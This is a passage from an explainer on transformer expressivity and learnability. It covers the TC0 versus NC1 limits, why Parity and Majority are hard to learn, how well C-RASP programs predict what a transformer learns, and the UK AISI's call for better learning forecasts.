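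For some problems, however, typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. If a circuit could work out the final order of five cups for most random lists of instructions, we could use it to do so for any list. After each instruction, we insert a random rearrangement and undo it before the next instruction. Merging each instruction with the rearrangements next to it gives a completely random list. We don't undo the last rearrangement, but we know what it was, so we can correct the answer for it. Repeating this with new random choices and taking the most common answer gives the correct order with high probability.

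If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer must fail on a substantial share of random lists once the lists are long enough. Whether a limit on expressivity affects average accuracy depends on the language and on how the test strings are chosen.

### Good weights can be hard to find

Training can also fail on a language that some setting of the weights recognises. Parity is the clearest example. It is hard to learn because its solutions lie in sharp minima and because averages over the data don't show which positions matter.

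Even when a short program can solve a task, a transformer may not learn to solve it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* argues that a large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together, so it may not find the simple one that solves the task. A small transformer might be more likely to find it.

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical model, a transformer still has a large error on Majority after polynomially many steps of gradient descent, even with exponentially many examples. Butoi and colleagues' transformers learned Majority almost perfectly, so the proof evidently doesn't describe ordinary training on the task. Because proofs about gradient descent depend on simplified networks and training procedures, they can be as misleading about practice as expressivity results.

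### How far to trust a forecast

The best argument for predicting learning from expressivity is that some failures don't depend on training. If no setting of the weights recognises a language at every length, better optimisers and more data can't produce one. The evidence that expressivity also predicts success is experimental but fairly broad. C-RASP correctly sorted all 17 regular languages in one study, and it predicted the number of layers needed for alternating blocks almost exactly. Zhou and colleagues could make tasks easier or harder by changing the length of the program each task required.

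These forecasts work because they depend on more than whether suitable weights exist. A C-RASP program has a fixed size and works at every input length, so it describes a simple solution, and training seems to favour simple solutions. TC0 includes many computations that no simple transformer performs, which may be why membership in TC0 predicts so little about what a transformer will learn.

The most serious objection is that the predictions concern strings of unlimited length, while people use transformers on strings of limited length. Without a computable bound on the training length needed, a transformer that fails at 500 tokens may have been trained on strings that were too short, and one that succeeds at 500 may still fail at 5,000, so neither result refutes the opposite prediction. Researchers also knew that transformers struggled with Parity and did well on Dyck-1 before they developed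 the C-RASP theory, so these cases are weaker tests than new languages would be. The results for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 also suggest that the choice of task and invalid strings can matter as much as whether a C-RASP program exists.

If a C-RASP program can recognise a language, there is good reason to expect a transformer trained on long and varied strings to generalise. If no such program exists, it makes sense to test the transformer for failures on long or deeply nested strings, even if its average accuracy is high. Whether a program exists does not reliably predict how accurate the transformer will be.

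The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has called for more detailed forecasts. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, it asks whether we can predict from a model's architecture which patterns in the data it will reliably learn, in what order, and with how much data and how large a model. For formal languages, C-RASP partly predicts which patterns a transformer will learn, but not the order. The bounds that Henry and colleagues proved on the amount of data don't yet cover even balanced brackets of one type.
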